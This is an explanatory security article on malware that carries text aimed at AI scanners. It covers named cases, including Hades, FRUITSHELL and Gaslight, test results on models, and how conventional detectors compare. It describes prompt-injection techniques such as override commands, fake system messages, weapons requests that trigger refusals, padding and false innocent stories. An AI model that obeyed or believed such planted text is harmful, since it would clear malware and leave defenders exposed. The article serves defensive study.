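# Do YARA rules, entropy checks, code parsing and behavioural rules still catch malware that carries text aimed at AI scanners?

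## Malware that addresses the AI scanner

Model-directed text is natural-language text placed in a file to influence a language model that analyses it. It has no effect when the program runs. Malware authors have added such text to scripts, software packages and compiled programs since 2025, because security companies and software teams now give suspicious files to language models and act on the answer. Some of the text claims that the file is harmless, and some contains a request so objectionable that the model refuses to continue. Researchers who publish these cases often add that older methods, which don't use a language model, still work on the same files, but the extent to which this is true varies by method.

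### How defenders check a suspicious file

Static checks examine a file without running it, so they take little computation and usually come first. A scanner computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact contents, and looks it up in lists of known malware. It also compares the contents with YARA rules, which are named sets of text and byte patterns, and may measure how random the data look or parse source code into its grammatical structure. Scanners for package registries such as npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python), where developers download shared code, can also use a package's history. Endor Labs, which scans such packages, compares a new release with the previous version and with popular packages with similar names. During one npm campaign, its system flagged malicious packages two to five minutes after publication.

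A sandbox is an isolated machine on which a defender runs a suspicious program and watches which files it opens, which processes it starts and which addresses it contacts. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, does this for open-source packages in its Package Analysis project. The vulnerability database OSV publishes the project's findings. One of them covers the npm package llm-context-compressor, which the project judged malicious because of what the package executes.

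Some files still need a human analyst. If the file is a compiled program, the analyst has to reverse engineer it, which is the slow work of figuring out what a program does from its machine code. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) mentions reverse engineering's reputation as "repetitive, soul-destroying work", which helps explain why analysts took an early interest in language models. The first tools were add-ons that put a model inside the analyst's usual software, and automatic processors that could sometimes explain a decompiled program in seconds. Later tools let a model operate the analysis software directly, in some cases with authority to run commands on the machine.

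AI triage is the use of a language model to read a suspicious file, or evidence extracted from it, and give a verdict or a priority. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026), a researcher at the software company JFrog, reports that many development teams now do this before they trust an npm package. Cohen thinks this is sensible because models are good at reading through obfuscation (the deliberate scrambling of code) and at stating in plain English what a file is meant to do, while static rules are bad at both. For compiled programs, a pipeline extracts the readable text from the sample and submits that to the model, as Fetterman (2026) describes in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, written for Cisco's Talos research group. In some pipelines the model's answer only helps an analyst, but in others it may settle the verdict. Check Point Research worried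 about the latter and expected malware authors to respond as they did when defenders introduced sandboxes, which they found hundreds of ways to evade.

### Why a model can mistake the file for an instruction

The weakness comes from how the scanner prompts the model. Its operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions telling the model that it is a malware analyst and must decide whether a file is dangerous. The software then pastes the file in directly afterwards. Cohen explains that the model receives all of this as one run of text and has no dependable way to tell where the instructions stop and the file starts. Unlike a JavaScript parser, which has exact rules for where a comment ends and code begins, a language model has only learned tendencies about which passages to follow. Operators can put markers around the file and tell the model to treat everything inside as evidence,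 which is good practice, but the model interprets the markers in the same way as it interprets everything else. ESET, a Slovak security company, calls this an architectural weakness of today's language models.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness by getting a model to treat untrusted input as an instruction. Cohen compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, but language models have no equally strict separation between instructions and data.

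Text aimed at the model can also work without the model obeying it. Many commercial models sit behind a guardrail, which Cohen describes as a separate safety layer that checks the model's input and output and substitutes a refusal when either looks like forbidden material. The guardrail may therefore block a file that the model itself could analyse. Because it checks the whole input at once, a passage about weapons can trigger it from anywhere in the file. Attackers still tend to put the passage at the top, where it can cause a refusal before AI agents that read the file in order reach any real code.

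### Four aims

The most direct use of such text is to get the scanner to judge the code safe. The npm package eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 took its name and description from a popular add-on for ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. In version 1.2.1, Koi Security found an unused string variable containing a request to forget everything the reader knew and a claim that the code was legitimate. The package contained no ESLint rules. When installed, it ran a script that collected the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker. Koi Security does not know whether the text ever fooled a scanner. The package's spread hardly depended on it. OpenSSF's Package Analysis had flagged version 1.1.6 in February 2024, but npm removed nothing, the vulnerability databases never listed version 1.2.1, and the package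 had been downloaded nearly 17,000 times when Koi wrote about it.

Other attackers try to make the AI scanner refuse to analyse their malware. In September 2026 ESET described a script in VBScript, a Windows scripting language, that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a loader that only this group uses to bring in further malware. One of the script's comments is a request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and had announced it earlier on the social network X. In Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, ESET's researchers say the group typically targets the transport and energy sectors. In other recent attacks the group had checked for running copies of IDA and Wireshark, two standard analysis tools, so adding text aimed at an AI scanner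 was a small further step.

A refusal helps the attacker only if the software around the model mishandles it. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) describes two ways the text can get a package through. It can steer the scanner into returning "clean", or it can make the scanner refuse and return no verdict, which a careless pipeline then records as a pass.

Bulk text serves a third purpose, which is to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. One npm package repeated the phrase "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times in its main JavaScript file, before the malicious script. If the scanner cuts the file off at the model's limit, the malicious part never reaches the model. This account relies on a short mention by ESET, which names neither the package nor the researchers who found it.

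The remaining aim is to give the scanner a false, innocent explanation of the code. FRUITSHELL is a reverse shell written in PowerShell, the Windows command language. A reverse shell connects from the victim's machine to the attacker's and waits for commands. According to Fetterman, a two-line comment at the top of the script tells AI readers that there is no need to analyse the file and that the script only generates prime numbers. It contains no code that does so. The comment also calls the script harmless, so it overlaps with the bid for a clean verdict, but it gives the model a false description to repeat in a summary as well. Over the following 15 months, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine more scripts from at least four actors. None of the scripts was a variant of FRUITSHELL.

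### Chronology, January 2025 to September 2026

Check Point Research published the first public analysis of such malware, a program named Skynet, in June 2025. FRUITSHELL is an older sample, which Fetterman dates to January 2025.

| Date | Case | Kind of program | Where the text sits | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | FRUITSHELL | PowerShell reverse shell | Two-line comment at the top | False innocent explanation |
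| June 2025 | Skynet | Windows program, apparently a prototype | String that the program builds in memory | Clean verdict |
| June 2026 | Hades | JavaScript credential stealer in Python packages | Block comment at the top | Refusal, by most accounts |
| June 2026 | Gaslight | macOS backdoor | Block of text inside the compiled program | Abandoned or refused analysis |
| September 2026 | GuardBreaker | VBScript downloader | Comment | Refusal |

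Skynet looked half-finished. It set up resources that it never used and printed the data it collected to its own output. It contained text instructing the model to ignore its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and answer with a fixed phrase reporting no malware. Check Point Research tried this text on two OpenAI models, and it failed on both. The researchers could only guess whether the malware's author meant it as a serious attempt, an experiment or a joke.

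A year later the attempts were more elaborate than the single block or header used in earlier cases. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac backdoor that the company ties with high confidence to North Korean activity. The backdoor carries 3.5 kilobytes of text containing 38 fake system messages, which imitate the wrapping that a triage program puts around a sample before sending it to the model. The messages report expired access tokens, exhausted memory, full disks and repeated failures. If the model treats them as real output from its own tools, it may abort or truncate the analysis as though its session had broken down. SentinelLABS also mentions leaked code from the worm family behind Hades, which contains a string intended to stop Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, from analysing it.

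Nobody has a full count. Fetterman reports 84 samples in four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026, but only one of those families, FRUITSHELL, shares its name with a case in the table, so the total is probably higher.

### The Hades file, part by part

Hades is part of the Shai-Hulud campaign, whose malware steals developers' credentials. Many versions are worms that use what they steal to publish infected versions of the developers' packages. Zscaler traces the campaign from npm in September 2025 to PyPI in March 2026. On 12 May 2026 the group behind it, TeamPCP, released the worm's complete source code, so similar code is now weak evidence of who wrote a given version. The Hades wave on PyPI began on 6 June, according to JFrog (2026). The Hacker News (2026) counted 37 malicious wheels (the standard format for Python packages) across 19 packages, and the security company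 Socket soon added 23 more package releases. SC Media explains that the name comes from references to Hades and Greek mythology in the GitHub repositories where the malware sends what it steals.

The payload is a JavaScript file, `_index.js`. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) gives the fullest measurements, taken from the copy in ensmallen, a package for machine learning on graphs. That copy is 5,378,775 bytes long. Lines 1 to 99 are a block comment, and all the executable code is on line 101. Unless the comment has extraordinarily long lines, nearly all of the five megabytes are on line 101.

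The comment contains fake system instructions and what Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* calls "policy-triggering content". JavaScript runtimes skip comments, so the text does nothing on the victim's machine. The lines Raj quotes are written as a classified briefing, with a claim that all safety guidelines are suspended and a request for instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons. This is meant to make the model refuse, and Cohen found similar text at the start of an npm sample from the same campaign. StepSecurity (2026), a company that protects software build systems, instead reports that the text tells the model to ignore the code below, classify the package as clean and write a safe report, and Zscaler repeats this account. The evidence for a refusal attempt is stronger because Raj prints the opening lines, but 99 lines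 could include both requests. Zscaler also lists two different hashes for the file, so the copies may have differed.

Line 101 opens with a `try` block around a call to `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs a string of text as code. A program can use `eval` to hide its real instructions until they run. The `try` block catches errors. Cohen notes that in the related npm sample, this meant that if anything in the payload broke, the installation still succeeded and nobody noticed.

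The input to `eval` is stored as a large array of character codes, such as 101 for "e" and 118 for "v". Converting the numbers to characters produces text that is still scrambled. A substitution function then replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, leaving digits and punctuation unchanged. This is a Caesar cipher, which programmers call ROT, for rotation. With a shift of three, "eval" becomes "hydo". The cipher keeps recognisable words out of the array, but a determined reader can undo it because the file contains the size of the shift.

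Raj found a short program beneath those two layers that decrypts the rest with AES-128-GCM, a standard modern cipher. The file also contains the key, which the malware needs to run unaided, so an analyst who has undone the outer layers can decrypt everything else. One decrypted piece downloads Bun, a runtime that executes JavaScript outside a browser. The main piece is the 776-kilobyte stealer. The encoding roughly accounts for the size of the whole file. Hexadecimal doubles the length of the encrypted data, and the array then uses three or four bytes for each character, which brings 776 kilobytes to about five megabytes. StepSecurity counted sixteen more components, each compressed and encrypted with its own key, including tools that read secrets from the memory of build machines.

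Once it runs, the stealer gathers credentials for GitHub, package registries and cloud services, along with SSH keys and the contents of password managers. It encrypts this data and uploads it to public GitHub repositories.

Python cannot execute JavaScript, so something has to fetch Bun and start `_index.js`. Socket distinguishes three loaders:

- A startup hook. Python processes files ending in `.pth` whenever the interpreter starts, and can run code in them. The first Hades packages included a file with a name ending in `-setup.pth` that downloaded Bun and ran the `_index.js` in the same package.
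- A compiled extension. In the bioinformatics packages, ensmallen among them, the trigger sits in a native library that Python loads when a program imports the package. Raj puts ensmallen's two libraries at about 57 megabytes each and found the package's visible start-up file, `__init__.py`, unchanged from the legitimate version.
- A hook without a payload. The package langchain-core-mcp has a `.pth` file but no `_index.js`. Its hook searches the directories from which Python loads modules, and one level below them, for a copy that something else has put there.

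Socket cannot tell why the payload is missing from langchain-core-mcp. The attacker may have been repairing the earlier hook, which could fail to find its own directory, or may have forgotten to include the file. The attacker may also have been testing a scheme in which one package delivers the loader and another delivers the payload. StepSecurity describes another loader, a scrambled one-line hook inside `__init__.py`, which does not match what Raj found in ensmallen. In all these variants, the Python code contains little beyond the trigger, and the theft happens in `_index.js`.

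## What the text does to AI triage

Text aimed at an AI scanner helps an attacker only if it changes the scanner's answer. In tests since mid-2025, results have ranged from no effect to a model classifying 30 of 35 malicious files as benign. Plain commands now mostly fail, but a believable false explanation still works on some models. A safety filter or a very large file can also leave the defender without a usable verdict, even when the text has not misled the model.

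### Commands and safety claims

The text in Skynet failed on both OpenAI models that Check Point Research tried, o3 and GPT-4.1, but those models are now mainly of historical interest. A larger, more recent test had the same outcome. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) took 35 Windows malware samples that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated malicious and added explicit commands to override the model's instructions. Gemini rated none of the altered samples benign.

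Claims that the code is safe had more effect in a study by Cloudflare, whose Workers service runs customers' scripts on its network. In March 2026, its threat researchers were investigating a surge of scripts that set up VPN and proxy tunnels when they found a Workers script with thousands of lines of repeated "Notice to AI" comments in several languages. In the experiment that followed, described in Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), the researchers took 100 scripts they had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, scattered similar comments through them at random, and had seven language models judge the results in 18,400 calls. The number of comments ranged from one to more than 1,000. Cloudflare doesn't name the models, but calls the cheaper, faster ones "non-frontier" and the flagship ones "frontier".

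Without added comments, the models flagged 67.3% of the scripts on average. Adding 20 comments or fewer cut one of the cheaper models' catch rate from 90% to 67%. Very large numbers of comments tended to backfire because most models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. With 1,000 comments, another cheap model flagged 91% of the scripts, and one flagship model's catch rate rose from 67% to 76%. But a third cheap model's catch rate fell by about the same amount with a few comments as with a thousand. Russian comments raised one model's catch rate by 14 percentage points, while some models were less likely to flag scripts with Estonian comments.

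Cloudflare also sorted the results by how much of each file the comments took up. The average catch rate was 53.3% when they made up less than 1% of the file and 99% when they made up more than 25%. Cloudflare concludes that a subtle lure works best, but the share depends on the size of the file as well as the amount of text. If each comment is 100 characters long, 20 comments come to less than 1% only in a file of more than 200,000 characters, and 1,000 comments exceed 25% only in a file of less than 400,000. The low-share group therefore leans towards large files, which the models often missed even when they contained no comments, and the high-share group leans towards small files, which the models nearly always caught. File size could explain much of the fall to 53.3% and the rise to 99%. The drop from 90% to 67% is better evidence because it compares one model's results on the same scripts.

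The 99% also doesn't measure false positives, because all 100 scripts were malicious. Some legitimate software contains notes and instructions for AI tools, and Cloudflare itself warns that a scanner could misclassify these programs.

Talos has tested the techniques it finds in real malware, and Fetterman reports that the best ones steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026), in the company's newsletter, repeats the figure without the word "best". There it reads like an average for all the techniques, which would make the threat look larger than Fetterman's wording does. Cadieux adds that the more advanced samples contain text designed for specific language models.

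The 35% is a rate per test run, which is also hard to convert into a number of missed files. It could mean that every file succeeds about a third of the time, in which case a defender who submits each file several times and keeps the most severe verdict will catch nearly all of them. But it could also mean that about a third of the files succeed every time, and then repeating the test won't catch any more of them.

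### A false account of the program

Choi and colleagues at 78ResearchLab in Seoul had more success with text that presents the malware as a legitimate security product, without giving the model orders. The text offers harmless reasons for features that would otherwise look suspicious. The executable code stays the same and the suspicious evidence stays visible, so the attack depends entirely on how the model interprets that evidence.

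Their scanner gives the model only the file's readable strings, the system functions it imports and its header data. The model returns a verdict of "benign", "unknown", "suspicious" or "malicious", a confidence score from 0 to 1, and brief reasons. The researchers ran each model once per file.

The experiment started with 50 Windows malware samples. Before any text was added, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed or hedged on 15 of them and rated the other 35 malicious. The researchers used those 35 to compare three models, then repeated the comparison on 40 Linux samples with the story adapted to Linux.

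| Model | Windows: benign | Windows: any verdict short of malicious | Linux: benign | Linux: any verdict short of malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

Gemini kept its malicious verdict on only four of the Windows files. The researchers later repeated the test and got 29 benign verdicts, compared with 30 the first time, so chance explains little of the result.

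GPT-5.5 Pro gave 71.4% of the Windows files a verdict milder than "malicious", and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 42.9%. Both models look immune if only a benign verdict counts as a success for the attacker, but security teams often work through the malicious files first, so a file that a model calls suspicious waits longer for an analyst.

These two percentages may overstate the text's effect. The 35 files are those Gemini had rated malicious, and GPT or Claude might have rated some of them only suspicious even without the text. In the study, GPT rated nine files suspicious both with and without the text, though these may not all be among the 35.

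The models' stated confidence fell even when their verdicts did not change. GPT's dropped by 0.074 on ten files that it rated malicious both times, and Claude's by 0.019 on 20 such files. These are small changes in a self-reported number, and they would matter mostly in a pipeline that acts only above a fixed confidence level.

The story probably had a weaker effect on Linux because it suited those samples less well than the Windows ones. Many of the Linux samples resembled botnet malware for small internet-connected devices. The success rate of a false explanation also depends heavily on its content. In a preliminary comparison on Windows, three versions of the story led Gemini to judge 40%, 51.4% and 82.9% of the same 35 files benign. A badly matched story can draw attention to the file. In small pilot tests, contradictory evidence led the model to describe the file as masquerading as something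 else.

The study covers only compiled programs. Its results don't apply directly to a script like the Hades file, because a scanner can give the model the script's code itself. Windows Defender also missed the altered Windows files more often, for reasons unrelated to the story's meaning.

### Refusals from outside the model

By most accounts, the text in the Hades file is meant to stop an AI scanner from giving an answer. Cohen tested a closely related file, the npm sample from the same campaign, in the ways people ordinarily use language models: through chatbots, the programming interfaces (APIs) that other software uses to call a model, the coding agent Claude Code, and a model running locally. Claude's guardrail, or safety filter, blocked the analysis in every set-up. Gemini's blocked it over the API, but the Gemini chatbot caught the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of the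 open model Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the obfuscated payload.

The filter can erase a correct analysis because it checks the model's answer as it is being written, as well as the file. A chatbot displays the answer as the model writes it, so in the blocked cases Cohen could watch the model point out the suspicious `eval`, the obfuscation and even the planted text. Then the filter replaced the unfinished answer with a refusal. An automated scanner that calls the model receives only the refusal, with no sign that the model was about to report malware.

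Cohen found that the results split by whether a filter came before the analysis, not by how capable the model was. A more capable model behind the same filter would therefore do no better.

Cohen's test is less clear about what triggers the filter. These filters also screen for malware, and Cohen doesn't describe a run without the weapons text, so some of the blocked set-ups might have refused the payload alone.

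*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a study of how Claude Opus 4.6 unscrambles code, gives some reason to suspect this. Wrong comments, legal threats and strings about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had no effect on the model in any of seven tests, and it dismissed them as dead code or prompt injection. It refused when readable code contained realistic malware logic, such as functions that build ransom notes. Prompts that described the job as security work also produced refusals, even with no malware in the file.

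A triage prompt always describes the job as security work, so the operator's wording could contribute to a refusal that seems to be caused by the attacker's text. The two studies differ in the task, the file and the text, and possibly in the filter settings, so they don't contradict each other. Separating these causes would require submitting the same malware under the same prompt with and without the text.

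At 1,000 comments or more, two of the flagship models in Cloudflare's experiment also sometimes failed to give a verdict, returning garbled text or refusals instead of an answer in the required format. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it calculated catch rates by comment share, so those rates cover only the calls that produced a verdict. A working pipeline would have to handle the other calls too.

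How often refusal text succeeds in real attacks is unknown. ESET, for example, reported no test of the GuardBreaker script on a model.

### Files too large to read

In Cloudflare's experiment, file size affected detection far more than the comments' content did. The models caught nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes, with or without added comments. In at least one size group, a moderate number of comments raised the detection rate by 4.9 percentage points.

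There are two reasons for this. First, the seven models' context windows held between 376 kilobytes and 2.8 megabytes of script, so the researchers had to shorten 47 of the 100 scripts and may have cut the malicious lines. Second, many of the large scripts were bundles, which combine a program with the public libraries it uses. Even when a whole bundle fitted in the window, models overlooked a few malicious lines among thousands of harmless ones. The lines they missed included code that sent stolen data out through Telegram.

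Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026), researchers at Socket and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found a similar problem in npm packages. In *CASHEWS*, they collected 4,884 real package files and tested 512 of the largest, all longer than 25,000 tokens (the units in which a model reads text, often a word or part of one). They used three models (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash) in two kinds of scanner. One asked the model for a verdict, and the other had several stages and followed the design of a commercial product. Depending on the model and scanner, only 69.1–85.7% of the files were analysed. When the researchers first shortened the code automatically, coverage rose to at least 98.8%, and the share of malicious files missed fell by up to 18.6 percentage points.

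Obfuscation makes the problem worse because scrambled text uses more tokens than ordinary text of the same length. "Hello World" takes two tokens, but a shorter machine-generated name such as `_0x50e6` takes six. When Noirot Ferrand and colleagues ran a one-line program that prints "Hello World!" through a common obfuscation tool, the program grew from 6 tokens to 790.

Context windows typically hold between 200,000 and one million tokens, including the operator's instructions. A scanner has to split, cut short or skip a file that doesn't fit. The npm package ai-sdk-ollama, which attackers compromised in June 2026, contained a 4.5-megabyte file that stored its payload as an array of 1,338,787 numbers. Even at one token per number, the array would exceed a one-million-token window.

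The Hades file stores its payload the same way and is larger still, at almost 5.4 megabytes. Its 99-line comment takes up very little of that, since the lines would have to average more than 540 characters each to reach 1% of the file. Without the comment, the file would still be too large for many AI scanners to read in full.

The result depends on how the scanner handles the excess. If it skips oversized files, the model receives nothing. If it keeps the beginning, the model receives the comment and the `eval` call at the start of line 101. Cohen notes that models are good at flagging a giant string passed to `eval` even when they can't decode it.

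This shortcut causes false positives. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues describe a harmless package, @kittycad/lib, that a model flagged only because it contained encoded code. They also cite earlier work by Wyss and colleagues, in which an obfuscated `eval` that only printed "Hello, World!" consistently caused false alarms. A model that flags the Hades file because of line 101 may have recognised only the code wrapped around the credential stealer, not the stealer itself.

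### Why the results differ

Several of the disagreements arise because the studies define attacker success differently. Choi and colleagues could report either 0% or 42.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the same files, depending on whether "suspicious" counts. Cloudflare counted the scripts that a model labelled malicious, Cohen checked whether any answer came back, and Fetterman counted outcomes that favoured the attacker.

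The studies also gave the models different inputs. A short passage of fluent English can stand out in a list of strings from a compiled program, even if it is a tiny part of the file. With a script, the model can compare the comment with the code next to it and detect a mismatch.

Researchers wrote or inserted the text themselves in the two largest experiments. Cloudflare acknowledges that its scripted comments may be less subtle than an attacker's own. The text in *ALIBI* was probably more careful than most of what attackers have used so far, and its 85.7% success rate on Gemini is better evidence of what attackers could achieve than of how well they usually do. Cohen and Check Point Research used real malware, but each tested only one file.

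The choice of model matters at least as much. The highest success rate in any of these studies was against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already old when the study appeared in September 2026. The two newer models in the same test never returned a benign verdict. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may well reject more false explanations.

However, a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists such text. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, tested six language models and one smaller model on finding vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. A model's accuracy on unaltered code had little correlation with how well it resisted misleading changes. This task is related to malware triage but not the same, but the result suggests that operators should test each new model on files with model-directed text before relying on it.

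Better reasoning helps even less with refusals and oversized files. Whether a filter blocks the Hades file depends on the vendor's settings, and Cohen expects the results to change as vendors adjust them. Larger context windows would let models read more of each file, but attackers can add padding with almost no effort, and Cloudflare's models missed malicious code even in files that fit in the window. Defenders therefore have to expect that AI triage will give no verdict on some malicious files, and that the conventional layers will have to catch those without the model's help.

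## Being unaffected by the text and catching the malware

In June 2026, Socket told defenders that the text at the top of the Hades file was not "a magical bypass against static detection". It said that YARA rules, entropy checks, AST parsing, string extraction, deobfuscation and behavioural rules "still work". AST parsing turns source code into an abstract syntax tree, a structured form that normally leaves out comments. String extraction pulls the readable text out of a file, and deobfuscation unscrambles code. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the passage about two weeks later in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), without adding a test.

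"Still work" could mean that the text doesn't change what these methods report, or that the methods catch the malware. A method can easily be unaffected by the text and still miss the malware. Socket published no test results for either claim.

### The argument in four premises

Conventional detection uses fixed rules, measurements, parsers or observed behaviour, with no language model reading the file. The argument that it still works on files like Hades has four premises:

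1. The text does not run, so the program does the same thing with or without it.
2. Conventional methods do not interpret natural language, so a false claim or an order in the text can't sway them.
3. The features that these methods measure do not change when an attacker adds the text.
4. The methods would have flagged the file without the text.

Premises 1 to 3 support the claim that a detector is unaffected. If D(file) is the verdict that a detector D gives on a file, "unaffected" means:

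D(file + text) = D(file)

The equation holds whether both verdicts are "malicious" or both are "clean", so a scanner that called every file clean would satisfy it. Only premise 4 supports the claim that the detector catches the malware, because it concerns how good the detector was before anyone added text.

Premise 1 holds. Skynet runs a few instructions to build its text in memory, but the text does not affect what the program does next. Premise 2 also holds, but it does not guarantee premise 3, because a method can react to text without understanding it. Microsoft's package scanner OSSGadget searches for the names of download commands such as `curl`. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* that OSSGadget raises many false alarms because it also matches these names in comments and documentation. A comment that mentions `curl` could therefore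 lead OSSGadget to flag malware it would otherwise miss.

Premise 3 can fail in a different way for each method on Socket's list:

- **YARA rules:** A rule with a condition on file size, or on where a pattern appears, can stop matching once text shifts the contents.
- **Entropy checks:** English is less random than encrypted data, so enough of it lowers the average for the whole file.
- **AST parsing:** The tree leaves out comments but keeps text that the attacker has put in a string variable.
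- **String extraction:** The text joins the extracted strings and may crowd out others if the tool keeps only a limited number.
- **Deobfuscation:** A tool with a size or time limit may give up earlier on a padded file.
- **Behavioural rules:** The program behaves the same way, but a sandbox with a size limit may never run a heavily padded copy.

There is some experimental evidence that a scanner can be unaffected by the text's meaning and still miss the malware. Choi and colleagues scanned their 50 Windows malware samples with Windows Defender, Microsoft's built-in antivirus. Defender detected 39 of the unaltered samples, but missed 10 of those 39 after the researchers added the false story about a security product. Defender does not interpret the story, and the researchers think the alterations disturbed file features that its signatures and heuristics depend on. They also changed timestamps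 and version details and padded the files, so the text alone may not have caused any of the missed detections.

Defender still held up much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which kept its malicious verdict on only four of 35 files.

### Catch rates before anyone adds text

Choi and colleagues also scanned their 40 Linux samples with Windows Defender. It detected none of the unmodified files, so added text could not have made the result worse. Defender is an extreme example of a detector for which premise 4 is false, but it mainly protects Windows computers, so this result is a poor guide to antivirus software in general.

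The evidence is much better for software packages. Guo and colleagues ran 11 detection tools, some in several versions, on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. The table shows selected results, with false-positive rates calculated from the study's published counts and the share of each tool's alarms that were correct.

| Scanner | How it decides | Malicious packages caught | Harmless packages flagged |
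|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| Packj, tracing mode | Also runs the package | 95.5% | 63.9% |
| OSSGadget | Text patterns | 91.6% | 79.3% |
| GuardDog | Code patterns, data flow and package metadata | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| GENIE | Strict data-flow queries | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| IntelGuard | Language model with examples of known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
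| SocketAI, rebuilt from its paper | Language model with the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |

The conventional tools' results vary so much because harmless and malicious packages use the same system functions. A function that starts another program can launch a build script or a reverse shell. Packj flags nearly everything that could do harm, which includes most popular packages. GENIE requires much stronger evidence and misses more than half of the malware. For example, its query for stolen system information matches only if data from at least three sources reach the same web destination.

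GuardDog, an open-source scanner from the monitoring company Datadog, does far better than either. It checks whether a package sends sensitive data to the network, and it ignores a list of legitimate install scripts. If all conventional scanners performed as well as GuardDog did here, Socket's statement would be roughly right for ordinary npm malware.

Guo and colleagues found no evasion technique in 80.3% of the malicious packages, so the overall catch rates mostly describe malware unlike the Hades file, which uses `eval` to run code that it constructs at runtime. GuardDog caught 7% of the packages in the study's category for this technique. The category contained only 149 packages, but the low rate fits how GuardDog works. Two of its 22 rules, for install scripts and suspicious web links, account for more than 90% of its detections. Hades starts from a Python hook or a compiled library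 on PyPI, so a rule for npm install scripts has nothing to match.

GuardDog's 89.9% may also be somewhat too high. To check that the packages in their collection were malicious, the researchers used GuardDog and OSSGadget to find code for human experts to examine. The experts then removed 1,367 packages as mislabelled. If some of these contained malicious code that neither tool had flagged, the final collection would favour both tools.

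### Newer malware and the cost of false alarms

A scanner's catch rate can also fall as malware changes. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), a study of PyPI packages, tested GuardDog on an older collection and on a newer one that runs to July 2024. GuardDog caught 94.4% of the malicious packages in the older collection and 68.1% in the newer one. The rate fell less, to 81.5%, on a third collection that the researchers made by obfuscating packages from the older one.

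The same researchers tested PyPI WareCheck, a set of malware checks built on YARA rules. It caught 99.2% of the malicious packages in the older collection, 88.0% in the newer one and 97.0% in the obfuscated one. In the older and newer collections, around half of the packages were harmless and about half of the alarms were false, so WareCheck flagged harmless packages roughly as often as malicious ones. The rules matched so broadly that a single file set off 31,242 alerts. WareCheck would probably flag many packages like those in the Hades attacks, but it would also flag many harmless ones.

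False alarms are a far worse problem on a real package registry because nearly all new releases are harmless. PyPI introduced a malware-scanning project in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it produced too many false positives, according to *One Detector Fits All* (2025). PyPI's maintainers said they could spend about 20 minutes a week reviewing false alarms. To stay within that limit, *One Detector Fits All* tuned its own detector to flag only 0.1% of harmless packages. In a live test, the detector caught 92 malicious packages, or 42.6% of the total, and raised 81 false alarms.

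Those 81 false alarms imply about 81,000 harmless releases. At GuardDog's false-positive rate on npm, that many releases would produce about 2,000 false alarms. The real number might be lower, since Guo and colleagues chose popular packages, which tend to set off more false alarms than a random selection. But a registry would still have to choose between missing more malware and reviewing far more alerts than its maintainers have time for.

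### Files that antivirus engines missed

Premise 4 is false in two of the known cases. Both involve VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus engines.

The first is FRUITSHELL, the PowerShell reverse shell with a comment about prime numbers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes it as publicly available and reports that attackers have used it in real operations, but does not state where it was published. Tihanyi's public GitHub repository, *PSSW100AVB*, contains a matching script, which Tihanyi presents as a tool for penetration testers (people who attack systems with the owner's permission).

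According to the repository's description, no antivirus vendor flagged the script as of 28 January 2025, but AI-based tools did flag a version without the comment. Once Tihanyi added the comment, VirusTotal's "Crowdsourced AI" feature, which displays AI-written assessments, classified the file as legitimate. If this is accurate, the comment stopped the only scanners that had recognised the script from detecting it. The antivirus engines may well have been unaffected by the comment, but they offered no protection.

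Tihanyi was advertising scripts that evade antivirus software, so the claim should be treated with some caution. The gap also seems to have been temporary, since Tihanyi writes that some vendors usually begin detecting the repository's scripts within two to three weeks, and warns that most vendors already flag an older reverse shell from 2022. This delay is a familiar weakness of signatures, and *MalGuard* (2025) reports that they struggle to keep up with new malicious code.

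The gap was longer for Gaslight, the Mac backdoor with 38 fake system messages. SentinelLABS reports that VirusTotal's static engines still did not flag it on 23 June 2026, a month after it was uploaded on 22 May. There is no sign that the fake messages caused this. The backdoor contains few other tricks against analysts, but it looks up system functions only as it runs, which keeps their names out of the list a scanner normally checks.

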